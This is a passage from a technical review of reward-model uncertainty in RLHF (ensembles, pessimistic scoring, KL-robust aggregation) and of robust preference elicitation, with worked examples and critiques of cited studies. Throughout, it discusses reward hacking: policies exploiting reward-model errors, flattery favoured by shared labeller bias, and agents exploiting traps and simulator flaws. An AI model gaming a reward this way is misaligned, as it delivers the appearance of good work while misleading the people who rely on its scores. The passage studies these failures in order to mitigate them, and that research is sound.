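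Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups of equal value and only the groups are independent. They argue that the multiplier would stay enormous because outcomes within a group are about equally attainable. In the extreme form of this assumption, a system can reach either every outcome in a group or none. Broad groups are unlikely to meet this assumption. An agent may be unable to produce one exact sequence of grid readings and still be nearly certain to reach some outcome in which the power stays on and the operators remain in charge. The formula uses the most attainable group, so a single group like this lowers the multiplier to about 1 and the requirement to about 4 bits. A defender could fairly reply that so broad a group would contain outcomes that people value very differently, but then the requirement depends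 on facts about human values that nobody has measured.

Their estimate for the coding agent has a further weakness. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Describing one exact future does take a lot of data, but the theorem counts the information needed to identify some safe outcome. If one outcome in 1,000 were safe, ten bits would be enough. For the bracket to reach a terabyte, $\varepsilon$ would have to be smaller than about $2^{-16\text{ trillion}}$.

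The theorem also assumes that what people value is independent of what is possible, and that the system knows its environment well enough to find the true maximum of a fixed objective. Marklund and colleagues note that companies commonly stop training early and deploy systems with frozen parameters, which do not explicitly maximise anything once deployed. They leave open whether such systems are safe. They also think a system could do better if its designers kept revising the objective as they watched it act, a case their theorem does not cover. Their claim that the results apply to any objective from current industrial development is therefore too strong.

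Despite these objections, an objective fixed in advance needs more information as its optimiser gets better at finding unusual outcomes, if preferences are intricate, safe outcomes are rare and the means of reaching them are unpredictable. Under these conditions, a limit on optimisation that was safe for a weak system may be too loose for a strong one, even if the reward model, dataset and measured divergence are the same.

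## Lowering scores where the model is uncertain

Pessimism lowers an answer's score in proportion to how uncertain that score is, so a high score counts for less when little evidence supports it. A limit on divergence, by contrast, restrains every answer in the same way, whether thousands of comparisons support its score or none do. To apply pessimism, developers need to know how uncertain each score is, but an ordinary preference model outputs only the score.

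### What a single score hides

A preference model can give two answers equal scores for very different reasons. Only two people may have compared them, each choosing a different one. Or 1,000 people may have compared them and split evenly, either because they saw little difference or because 500 strongly prefer one answer and 500 strongly prefer the other.

More comparisons reduce uncertainty only when it comes from scarce data, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty. The standard error of the estimated Bradley–Terry score gap between two answers is about $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share that favours one answer. For an even split, it falls from 1.4 with two comparisons to 0.06 with 1,000. If people disagree, further comparisons measure the split more exactly but do not reduce the disagreement. Researchers usually class such disagreement,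 along with random noise, as aleatoric uncertainty.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that a preference held with 51 per cent confidence produces the same label as one held with 99 per cent. They recommend recording the labeller's confidence and fitting the model to it with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities.

Uncertainty from scarce data should be treated differently from uncertainty caused by disagreement. Developers can collect more comparisons where data are scarce and then revise the lowered score. Lowering a score because people disagree, however, is a decision about whose preferences count. Suppose half of all users value one answer at 10 and half at 0, while everyone values another at 4. The first has the higher average, but a large enough penalty on disagreement favours the second. If the penalty is applied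 to every answer, it lowers the scores of those that only some people love. If the system can tell the two groups of users apart, it can instead give each group the answer it prefers.

### Three ways to combine an ensemble

The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, for the same task. The models use different random seeds or learn from different random samples of the comparisons. They tend to agree where the data determine the score and differ where they must extrapolate.

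*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) introduced three rules for combining the members' scores. The first takes the mean. The second uses the lowest score any member gives. (Minimax regret, covered in the next section, compares worst-case regrets instead of worst-case scores.) The third takes the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance, where the developers choose $\lambda$.

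Suppose three reward models score option A at 2, 2 and 2, and option B at 6, 4 and −1. Taking the mean ranks B higher, by 3 to 2, while taking the minimum ranks A higher, by 2 to −1. B's scores have a variance of 13, so the third rule gives B a score of $3 - 13\lambda$ and A a score of 2. It therefore ranks A higher if $\lambda$ exceeds 1/13, or about 0.08.

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who shifts weight towards the members with the lowest scores and pays a price, in KL divergence, for departing from equal weights. (Robust training finds the worst nearby data distribution in the same way.) With $Q$ for the adversary's weights and $p$ for the original ones, the effective score is

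$$\tilde r = \min_Q \Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p)\Big\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

For option B at $\beta = 1$, the average of $e^{-6}$, $e^{-4}$ and $e^{1}$ is 0.913, so the effective score is $-\ln 0.913$, or 0.09. The adversary puts 99 per cent of the weight on the model that scored B at −1. At $\beta = 10$, the penalty for shifting weight is larger, and that model gets only 48 per cent of the weight. The reweighted mean is 2.09 and the divergence penalty adds 0.46, so the effective score is 2.55. Option A stays at 2 because its scores do not differ. The choice changes from A to B as $\beta$ rises past about 4.5.

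As $\beta$ grows, the effective score approaches the mean, and as it approaches zero, the effective score approaches the minimum. For large $\beta$ one can also expand the formula as

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \dots,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma^2$ the variance. Stopping after these two terms gives the third rule, with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. This version is exact if the possible scores follow a normal distribution.

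| Rule | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 3 | B |
| Minimum | 2 | −1 | A |
| Effective score, $\beta = 10$ | 2 | 2.55 | B |
| Mean minus variance$/2\beta$, $\beta = 10$ | 2 | 2.35 | B |
| Effective score, $\beta = 1$ | 2 | 0.09 | A |
| Mean minus variance$/2\beta$, $\beta = 1$ | 2 | −3.5 | A |

In the last row, the two-term version scores B at −3.5, although no member scored it below −1. Hahami and colleagues note this problem at small $\beta$, but still recommend the two-term version as the default for small ensembles, because the finer shape of the distribution is hard to estimate from a few scores. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71 per cent.

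Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ for this discount as for the KL penalty in training, though they say the two values need not match. With a shared $\beta$, developers who let the policy move further also discount uncertain scores more heavily. In the example, at $\beta = 1$, training on the mean score would multiply the odds of B against A by $e^{3-2}$, or 2.7, while training on the effective score would multiply them by $e^{0.09-2}$, or 0.15. Their argument for the formula is theoretical.

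Probability theory alone does not require such caution. If each of the three reward models were equally likely to be right, B would have the highest expected value, 3. Hahami and colleagues also derive a version with the signs reversed, $+\beta \log \mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta}]$, by treating $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that an answer is optimal and averaging over the uncertainty. This version raises B's score to 3.41 at $\beta = 10$. Pessimism protects against bad outcomes, which makes sense when the ensemble is a poor sample of the possibilities or when a bad choice does more harm than the scores reflect.

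### Why the best-fitting model can fail

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares two ways of choosing an option. One picks the option that the best-fitting model scores highest. The other, a pessimistic method, subtracts a margin of error from each score and picks the option with the highest lower bound. In a constructed case with four options, the best-fit choice has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for any number of comparisons $n > 1$, while the regret of the pessimistic choice shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, with high probability.

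In a simpler example, a good answer is truly better than an ordinary one by 1 and wins 731 of 1,000 comparisons against it. A rare answer is truly worse than the ordinary one by 1 and is compared with it only once, with a 27 per cent chance of winning. If it wins, the best-fitting gap is infinite, or as large as the developers allow, so the best-fitting model ranks the rare answer first. The regret is then 2, and the expected regret is 0.54. Adding a million comparisons between the other two answers does not change the expected regret.

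A pessimist would calculate a lower bound on how much better each answer is than the ordinary one. At 95 per cent confidence, the bound is about 0.9 for the good answer and, based on its one win, about −2.9 for the rare answer, so the pessimist picks the good answer.

The general argument takes only a few steps. Let $\hat r(y)$ be the fitted score of answer $y$, and let $u(y)$ be a margin wide enough that every true score lies within it. Write $\hat y$ for the chosen answer and $y^*$ for the truly best one. Then

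$$\text{regret of the best-fit choice} \le u(y^*) + u(\hat y), \qquad \text{regret of the pessimistic choice} \le 2\,u(y^*).$$

The true score of the pessimistic choice $\hat y$ is at least its lower bound, which is at least the lower bound of $y^*$. That bound is at most $2u(y^*)$ below the true score of $y^*$, so the true score of $\hat y$ is too. This guarantee doesn't depend on the uncertainty about the chosen answer. The bound for choosing the highest fitted score does, and that method tends to select answers with large uncertainty.

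Pessimism therefore works well if the data make $u(y^*)$ small, a condition known as coverage. The comparisons must provide good information about the best options, but they can leave bad ones almost unexplored. Zhu and colleagues make this exact for scores that are weighted sums of features $\phi(y)$. Apart from a factor that depends on the number of features, the range of scores and the chosen level of confidence, the margin is

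$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{(\phi(y)-v)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(\phi(y)-v)},$$

where $v$ is a reference set of features and $\Sigma$ averages the products of the feature differences in the recorded pairs. If labellers compared answers that differed in politeness but hardly ever in accuracy, the margin is small for a politer answer and enormous for a more accurate one. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for a given degree of coverage, no method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

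If the data do not cover the best option, pessimism will probably miss it. The guarantee then holds only relative to the options that the data do cover.

The reference $v$ matters because comparisons reveal only differences between scores. Suppose three reward models score a reference answer at 0, 5 and 10, answer C at 1, 6 and 11, and answer D at 3, 5 and 7. C looks more uncertain than D because its raw scores vary more. Subtracting the reference scores gives 1, 1 and 1 for C, and 3, 0 and −3 for D. The models agree on how much better C is than the reference, but disagree on whether D is better or worse. Developers who penalise the spread of raw scores would therefore wrongly penalise C more than D.

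The theory assumes known features and a correct Bradley–Terry model, so its margin does not apply directly to a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in ordinary training serves as a substitute, since it keeps the policy near familiar text. This substitute is crude, because an answer can be common under the reference policy even if no one has compared it with other answers on the feature that matters.

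### Tests on language models

Some of the original ensemble experiments used reward models with 44 million parameters and training data in which 25 or 35 per cent of the labels were noisy. The ensembles performed well under best-of-N and PPO, and at the lower noise level, extending PPO to 10,000 steps brought no marked decline. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* concludes that its method removes the need for early stopping. This conclusion is too strong, because experiments with random label noise do not test how the method handles a bias that every member learns.

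In *From Curiosity to Caution* (April 2026), Yu, Wu and Block tested a method that takes less compute and needs only one reward model. They train a small network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The predictor makes larger errors on unfamiliar answers, so they subtract a multiple of this error from the reward. The method adapts an idea from robotics and games, where researchers encourage exploration by rewarding an agent for large prediction errors.

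They drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), the harder MATH-500, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They had trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K questions. The table gives the highest accuracy reached at any number of draws, followed by the accuracy at 512.

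| Questions | Reward only | Penalty only | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, combining the reward with the penalty worked best, and accuracy fell 1.5 percentage points from its peak, compared with 7.7 for the reward alone. (According to the text, accuracy rose with every increase in the number of draws, which does not match that loss.) On the two harder sets, the penalty worked better without the reward. This reflects a failure of the reward model more than a success for pessimism, because without the reward, the method picks whichever answer looks most typical.

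Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example, the top-scoring answer out of 1,000 was long and wrong, and did not end in the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th place. Typical answers follow the format, which helps them pass an automatic check.

When the penalty used a random network's representation instead of the reward model's, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 draws was at most 74.9 per cent, compared with 81.0 per cent for the best setting of the main method. Larger predictors reproduced the representation more accurately but gave worse results, probably because they also reproduced it well for unfamiliar answers. The experiments used one small language model and mainly one reward model, on tasks with checkable answers. The penalty could do more harm in open-ended writing, where an unusual answer may be the best one.

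### Discounting disagreement as well

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses both kinds of uncertainty. Five estimates of an action's long-term value supply a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma_m$. Three simulated annotators rate the reward, and the spread of their ratings is $\sigma_h$. With the settings in the experiments, the agent picks the action with the highest

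$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \sigma_m + \sigma_h}.$$

In the main test, an agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid towards a goal. Three trap squares offer an attractive reward but count against the true objective. In the last 100 episodes, a standard agent visited traps 4,289.5 times on average and the discounting agent visited them 274 times, a reduction of 93.6 per cent. Three methods that do not use the annotators' disagreement, and instead constrain the agent or penalise unfamiliar actions, did no better than the standard agent.

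On a smaller grid with one trap, the standard agent visited the trap 16.2 times. Discounting by the spread of the value estimates alone reduced this to 4, discounting by annotator disagreement alone to 9, and using both to about 0. Measuring the uncertainty without discounting for it reduced the number of visits to 13.5.

These results provide little evidence about real disagreement, because Singha designed the annotators to disagree at the traps. One rates traps low, one moderately high and one erratically. If all three had rated the traps highly, the spread in their ratings would not have revealed the problem. Avoiding traps was also not enough for the agent to do the task well, since its true return was still negative (−4.0, compared with −19.8 for the standard agent). Some of the figures conflict. The paper reports a gap of 3.2 between observed and true return, but the averages, 9.1 and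 −4.0, differ by 13.1. Another table lists 10 trap visits instead of 274 for the same method and grid size.

Singha also tested two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d. In Walker2d, the returns of standard agents rose to about 350, while the discounting agent stayed near 110, close to a reference policy trained with a penalty on jerky movement. Singha takes the higher returns as evidence that the standard agents exploited flaws in the simulator. This interpretation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect.

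The formula also raises the scores of uncertain actions when their value is negative, because dividing a negative value by a larger number brings it closer to zero. Subtraction avoids this. For example, an action worth −10 with a total spread of 4 gets a score of −2 and ranks above an action that is certainly worth −3. Singha's proofs that the formula penalises uncertainty assume a positive value. Scores fitted to comparisons have no natural zero, so developers would have to choose one before using the formula.

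### When every member makes the same mistake

All these methods rely on errors showing up as disagreement between reward models or as unfamiliar inputs. If labellers like flattery, every reward model trained on their choices may score a flattering answer at 5 and an honest one at 4. The variance between models is then zero, and the mean, the minimum and the effective score are all higher for the flattering answer.

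Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles did better than single reward models, both in reinforcement learning and in picking the best of several answers. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalised better than those whose members differed only in their final training. But even separate pretraining did not eliminate reward hacking, because in several cases all the members made similar errors.

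Adding more members does not solve this. If each member's error has a variance of 1 and any two errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the error of the mean over $K$ members has a variance of

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}.$$

If each member's error has variance 1 and any two members' errors have correlation $\rho = 0.5$, the variance of the mean error is 0.6 for five members and 0.505 for a hundred, so a hundred such members are no better than two independent ones. The spread of the members' scores also understates the error in their mean. With five members, the standard error estimated from the spread is about 0.32, when the true figure is 0.77.

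*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (August 2026) makes a similar point in terms of regret, meaning how much worse the selected answer is than the best candidate. It assumes that the judges' errors are light-tailed, and bounds both this regret and how far the selected answer's score overstates its quality. The bounds depend on how much of the judges' joint error remains in the combined score. Disagreement between judges can reveal errors specific to one judge, but not an error they all share.

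Measuring the correlation between pairs of judges is not enough either, according to work this paper cites. Suppose three judges each fail on 3 per cent of answers, and each pair fails together on 1 per cent. All three may fail together on 1 per cent of answers, or they may never do so. The pairwise figures are the same in both cases, but the ensemble gives no warning only when all three judges fail together.

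The main way to reduce errors shared across an ensemble is to make its members more different. Pretraining each member separately helps but takes a lot of compute, and ensembles that use less compute share more of their parameters. According to the survey of earlier work in *UMM-RM* (2025), some ensembles share one large network and differ only in the final layer. Others give each member its own small set of adjustments throughout the network, and one comparison found these more effective against reward hacking. There is also evidence that many errors are specific to one model. When Bukharin and colleagues searched for bad answers that one reward model overrated, another reward model seldom overrated the same answers.

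Taking the minimum score in an ensemble does not correct errors that its members share. According to Hahami and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum did worse than the mean in some cases, which Hahami and colleagues attribute to small or correlated ensembles. One member's mistakenly low score can also rule out a good answer. Penalising disagreement may even steer a policy towards shared errors, because they become the easiest errors to exploit. Developers need evidence from outside the ensemble to find them.

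### Can conservative training backfire?

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim that training a policy more conservatively (with a larger penalty weight $\beta$) on recorded comparisons makes reward hacking worse if the policy later trains on its own answers. They propose that such a policy produces less varied answers, that the reward models disagree more about these answers, and that further training exploits the disagreement.

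The researchers trained three versions of Qwen3-14B by direct preference optimisation, with $\beta$ at 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38. They then trained each version on GSM8K questions, using the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward. To measure hacking, they divided the learned reward and the true accuracy by their starting values, subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and added up the positive differences over the run. The totals increased with $\beta$, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

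Three runs are too few to support the claim. If $\beta$ had no effect, three totals would come out in increasing order one time in six. The paper gives no standard errors or repeated runs, although it recommends at least three repeated runs for future tests. It also fits a curve with three adjustable numbers to the three points and uses that curve to recommend a safe limit for $\beta$. The researchers concede that such a fit is exact by construction.

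The measure may have produced the pattern. In the run with the smallest $\beta$, the difference fell as low as −3 million, which is possible only if one of the starting values was almost exactly zero. If that value was the accuracy, nearly every later correct answer made the difference hugely negative. Negative differences count as zero in the total, so the least conservative policy would appear to do little hacking even if it did a lot. The penalty in the second stage also grew with $\beta$, so the runs differed in more than their starting policies.

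The results don't support the proposed mechanism either. The three policies' outputs were almost equally varied, with entropies of 0.81 to 0.82, and the most conservative policy became slightly more varied during further training. Its answers were also closer to the reward models' training data than the other policies' answers were, although the paper concludes that conservatism pushes answers away from those data. The paper also states that entropy cannot rise with $\beta$, but its appendix derives the opposite and omits a term that depends on the reference policy. In general, entropy can rise or fall as $\beta$ increases, because a larger $\beta$ pulls the policy back towards the reference policy, which may be more or less varied.

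Disagreement among the reward models rose with $\beta$, from 1.80 to 2.09. But the policies were trained on the average of the three scores, with no deduction for disagreement, so the experiment did not test pessimistic scoring. If later training did exploit the disagreement, that would be a reason to lower scores where the models disagree.

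## Recommending when preferences are only partly known

An ensemble contains a handful of the preference models that fit the data. When the models have only a few parameters, a program can keep every model that fits. Decision-support software, which helps people choose between flats, treatments or public policies, often does this. It discards every utility function that contradicts the user's answers, assigns no probabilities to the rest, and looks for an option that is acceptable under all of them.

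Let $W$ be the set of weights that fit the answers so far, and $u(x;w)$ the utility of option $x$ for a user with weights $w$. Maximin utility picks the option with the best worst case:

$$x_{\text{maximin}} = \arg\max_x \min_{w \in W} u(x;w).$$

Minimax regret picks the option that could fall least far behind the best alternative:

$$x_{\text{regret}} = \arg\min_x \max_{w \in W} \max_{x'} \big[u(x';w) - u(x;w)\big].$$

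The second rule minimises the option's maximum regret. In *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani describe this as the result of a game in which an adversary chooses the user's weights after seeing the recommendation. Maximum regret is a tight upper bound on the loss, and is zero only if the option is best under every remaining weight.

Suppose a tenant is choosing between two flats, each scored for location and quiet. Her utility is $w$ times the location score plus $1-w$ times the quiet score, and her answers so far put $w$ between 0.3 and 0.8. Flat A scores 10 for location and 4 for quiet, so its utility is $4 + 6w$. Flat C scores 6 for both, so its utility is always 6.

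| Flat | Utility at $w = 0.3$ | Utility at $w = 0.8$ | Worst utility | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.8 | 8.8 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 2.8 |

The maximin rule leads to C, because its worst case is better by 0.2, although the tenant may lose 2.8 by taking it. Minimax regret leads to A. Maximin makes sense if anything below 6 would be a disaster, but here it risks a large loss for a slightly better worst case.

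Minimax regret also has a drawback, which is that adding an option can change its recommendation between the existing ones. Suppose flat E, which scores (4, 11), comes on the market. Its maximum regret is 3.4, the highest of the three, so the program does not recommend it. But E is worth 8.9 at $w = 0.3$, which raises the maximum regret of A to 3.1 and that of C to only 2.9. The recommendation therefore switches from A to C, although neither flat has changed and the tenant has said nothing new. Maximin still recommends C.

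### What one wrong answer does

The lower limit of 0.3 came from the tenant's choice between A and flat B, which scored (3, 7) and is no longer available. Before the program presented that choice, $w$ could be anywhere between 0 and 1. The two flats are equally good at $w = 0.3$, so choosing A puts $w$ above 0.3.

Suppose the tenant's true $w$ is 0.8. She values A at 8.8 and B at 3.8, but she taps B by mistake. The program infers that $w$ is below 0.3, where A is worth less than C. It therefore recommends C and calculates a maximum regret of zero, but her actual regret is 2.8.

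Later answers cannot fix this, because they only remove weights from the set. Adam and Destercke, in *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret*, give a similar example with sandwiches and point out that a wrong utility formula can have the same effect as a wrong answer.

The usual way of choosing questions also keeps the mistake from being detected. The program asks a question only if either answer would fit some of the remaining weights, so the answers never contradict one another. A question to which all the remaining weights give the same answer would expose the error. If the program asked the tenant to choose between A and C, she would pick A, which requires $w$ to be above one third and so would rule out every remaining weight.

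### Choosing the next question

The obvious next question, one that halves the range of $w$, may not improve the guarantee. Suppose $w$ is between 0.3 and 0.8, and the question's two options tie at 0.55. If the answer puts $w$ below 0.55, A could still be worse than C by 0.2, the same as before the question.

In the current-solution strategy, the user compares the current recommendation with the option that could beat it by the most. Here she compares A with C, which tie when $w$ is one third. Whichever flat she picks is then the best under every remaining weight, so a single correct answer brings the maximum regret to zero. The answer shows only whether $w$ is above or below one third, but that is enough to choose the flat.

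Under maximin, the same question doesn't help, because the guarantee is 6 beforehand and still 6 after either answer. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that no set of questions raises the maximin guarantee if a system can recommend any blend of its options, as when a public body divides a budget between programmes. The proof does not extend to minimax regret.

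The current-solution strategy is fast and works well in practice, but it does not guarantee that regret will fall by any particular amount. A more thorough method, which takes more computing, calculates the maximum regret that would remain after the least helpful answer to each possible question, and asks the question for which this is lowest. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, found a shortcut for questions that ask a user to pick her favourite of $k$ options. The best such question offers the $k$ options that would make the best shortlist, judged by how well she would do by taking her favourite.

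After she picks a favourite from a shortlist, the program can recommend it, so using the shortlist as a question leaves no more regret than letting her keep her pick. Conversely, replacing each item in a question with the option the program would recommend if she chose that item produces a shortlist that leaves no more regret than the question did. The lowest achievable regret is therefore the same for shortlists and questions, and the best shortlist achieves it in either use. Viappiani and Boutilier prove a matching result for Bayesian elicitation and find that it is robust to two common models of noisy answers.

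Asking for more information at once can also produce worse answers. *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses simulated users to test methods that ask people to judge small sets of options. Larger sets contain options closer in value, which the simulated users misordered more often. As a result, the paper's two new methods were better at finding the best option with sets of four than with sets of five.

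### When to stop or hand the decision to a person

Because maximum regret bounds the loss, a program can use it to decide when to stop asking questions. If the tenant does not mind losing 0.5, the program can recommend A immediately, since A's maximum regret is 0.2. If she will accept a loss of only 0.1, the program should ask her to compare A with C first.

Adam and Destercke's algorithm stops when regret falls below a threshold, when it has asked the maximum number of questions, or when the answers become too inconsistent. An organisation could act on the recommendation in the first case and pass the decision to a person in the other two, along with the options still in contention and the questions whose answers conflict. Destercke (2026) lists two other uses for a detected inconsistency: repairing the recorded answers and opening a critical dialogue with the user.

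A threshold on regret alone would not have helped the tenant who tapped the wrong flat, because the program would have stopped immediately with a reported regret of zero. Developers can guard against this by having the program use one or two questions to test comparisons it considers settled, and ask again if an answer contradicts its conclusion. This check matters most when the decision is hard to reverse. Developers also need to explain what a threshold such as 0.5 means by comparing it with the difference between two flats that the tenant knows.

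### Robust elicitation for allocating scarce resources

Vayanos and colleagues developed their method for decisions such as who should get scarce housing or a donor kidney. The user is a policymaker choosing among whole allocation policies, each with perhaps 10 or 20 attributes, such as its effectiveness and its results for different groups. The policymaker's utility for a policy is a weighted sum of its attributes. Surveys that ask about such preferences usually have about ten questions, to avoid tiring people, so the method chooses questions to improve the final recommendation rather than to measure the weights precisely.

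In the offline setting, the system fixes all its questions in advance, for example for a paper questionnaire. It solves

$$\max_{\text{questions}}\;\min_{\text{answers}}\;\max_{x}\;\min_{w \in W(\text{questions},\,\text{answers})} u(x;w),$$

or the equivalent problem for minimax regret. In words, it looks for the questions that will support the best guarantee even if the answers turn out to be as unhelpful as possible. In the online setting, each question can depend on earlier answers. Planning the whole sequence would be too hard, so the system chooses each question as if it were the last.

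The method allows for some inconsistency. If the user prefers $x_k$ to $y_k$ in question $k$, the system requires only that

$$w^\top (x_k - y_k) \ge -\varepsilon_k, \qquad \varepsilon_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_k \varepsilon_k \le \Gamma.$$

The budget $\Gamma$ limits the total size of the errors. Vayanos and colleagues suggest setting it from the expected random variation in a user's judgements, so that it grows with the square root of the number of questions. Their calculation is a rough guide, because they treat the errors $\varepsilon_k$ as normally distributed, although these errors cannot be negative.

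This allowance covers hesitation between similar options much better than it covers slips. With a budget of 0.5, the tenant's mistaken answer would put $w$ below 0.35 instead of 0.3. The program would still recommend C, with a maximum regret of 0.1. The budget would have to be 5, the full difference in value between A and B, to keep her true weight of 0.8 in the set.

On random synthetic problems, the method performs well by its own standard, guaranteed utility. Vayanos and colleagues scale this from 0, the guarantee before any question, to 1, the guarantee with full knowledge of the weights. Offline, the guarantee was 0.62 after one well-chosen question and 0.78 after ten, but only 0.56 after ten random questions. Choosing ten questions took over two hours of computing on average. Online, each question took less than a second to choose, and the worst guarantee among 50 simulated users was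 0.91 after ten questions, compared with 0.54 for random questions and at most 0.50 for four published methods.

Comparing methods by guaranteed utility favours the new robust method, which is designed to maximise it. Its advantage is smaller when methods are compared by the true rank of the option they recommend. After ten questions, the average rank was 4.3 for the robust method and 4.0 for its best rival, which uses Bayesian updating. In the worst case, the ranks were 13.9 and 19.4, so the robust method mainly protects users whom the other methods serve badly.

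In the online setting, the minimax regret version lowered the worst guaranteed regret to 0.38, compared with 0.77 for random questions. The paper also claims that its offline version halves worst-case regret, but the averages it reports fall from 0.66 to 0.51, a reduction of less than a quarter.

The case study concerns housing for homeless people in Los Angeles. Using records of 22,165 people from 16 American communities, the researchers built 25 candidate policies with 17 attributes each, 14 of them about fairness. After seven questions, the online method reliably recommended the best policy if the policymaker's answers were consistent, and one of the top six if they were not. Misjudging how inconsistent the policymakers were changed the worst true rank of the online recommendations by only about half a place on average. But these policymakers were simulated too, and they all had the linear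 utility that the method assumes.

Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tested the method on 193 paid online workers, who compared policies for allocating critical-care beds to COVID-19 patients. Each worker answered one series of questions chosen by the robust method and one chosen at random, with the order of the series randomised, and then chose between the two resulting recommendations. The researchers report that the robust method outperformed random questions by 21 per cent at recommending policies with a higher utility. This is useful evidence that the method works with real answers, but the workers were not responsible for hospital policy, and a choice between two recommendations does not show how far either was from the best policy available.

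### Bayesian elicitation with noisy answers

The Bayesian film recommender described at the start never discards a weight, unlike the set-based method, but it requires an assumption about how often people err. Ideally, its next question is the one with the greatest expected value of information, which is the average improvement an answer would bring to the recommendation.

Suppose the program starts with all values of $w$ between 0 and 1 equally likely, and assumes that the tenant answers wrongly 10 per cent of the time. After she taps B by mistake, the probability that $w$ is above 0.3 is

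$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.3} \approx 0.21.$$

The program still recommends C, but with an expected regret of 0.39 instead of a guarantee of zero, so it has a reason to keep asking questions. If it then asks her to compare A with C and she correctly chooses A, the probability that $w$ is above one third rises from 20 to 69 per cent, and the recommendation changes to A. The set-based program could not undo the mistake.

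The assumption about errors affects when the program stops. At $w = 0.8$, the two flats differ so much in value that the Bradley–Terry formula gives the tenant's slip a probability of only 0.7 per cent. Under this formula, the expected regret of C after the slip is 0.12, so the program is more likely to stop too early. A model of real users may need both kinds of error.

Bayesian guarantees hold only on average, and only if the starting probabilities and the error model are about right. The other common objection to Bayesian methods is the amount of computation they need. Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, consider them too slow for many real-time uses. Speed depends on the method, however, and the film recommender's approach can handle very large catalogues.

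### Possibilistic elicitation

Adam and Destercke attach a certainty between 0 and 1 to each answer. Weights that agree with the answer keep a possibility of 1, while weights that contradict it drop to 1 minus the certainty. When the certainty is 1, this is the ordinary set-based method. The user can state her certainty, or the developers can set one value for all answers.

If the tenant's mistaken answer has a certainty of 0.7, weights above 0.3 keep a possibility of 0.3. The program calculates the maximum regret of C twice. Among the fully possible weights it is 0, and among all weights with a possibility of at least 0.3 it is 4, which occurs at $w = 1$. The two figures get weights of 0.7 and 0.3, so the extended regret is

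$$0.7 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 4 = 1.2.$$

The figure for A is 2, so the program still recommends C, but C's figure of 1.2 is high enough to justify another question. Asked to compare C with A, she chooses A, again with a certainty of 0.7. No weight fits both answers, and the highest remaining possibility is 0.3. The degree of inconsistency is the shortfall from 1, which is 0.7. The program can detect that something is wrong, but it can't identify which answer.

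A Bayesian program loses this signal when it rescales its probabilities to sum to one. Adam and Destercke count keeping it as a major advantage of their method, but the advantage is smaller than they suggest, because developers of a Bayesian system could also check, before rescaling, how improbable the recorded answers were.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users who answered correctly 70 per cent of the time and at random otherwise. Each user had 30 options with four attributes, each scored from 0 to 1. The program asked up to 15 questions and stopped at the first contradiction, sometimes as early as the third question. Average true regret was 0.105 for the ordinary set-based method, 0.081 at a certainty of 0.9, and 0.044 at 0.7. They had not yet tried ways to resolve a contradiction and continue.

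Treating answers as less certain slows progress when they are correct, because weights that the answers contradict still contribute to the regret. The extended regret is also an upper bound on the loss only while the answers are consistent, so the guarantee no longer holds when answers conflict, which is when it is most needed.

### Caution, questions and computing

The tenant's single wrong answer leads to quite different reports under the different methods. All of them start with $w$ between 0 and 1.

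| How the program treats the answer | Weights it keeps | Recommendation | Regret it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| As certainly right | 0 to 0.3 | C | At most 0 |
| With an error budget of 0.5 | 0 to 0.35 | C | At most 0.1 |
| As right with probability 0.9 | All, with unequal probability | C | 0.39 expected |
| As right with certainty 0.7 | All, with unequal possibility | C | 1.2 extended |
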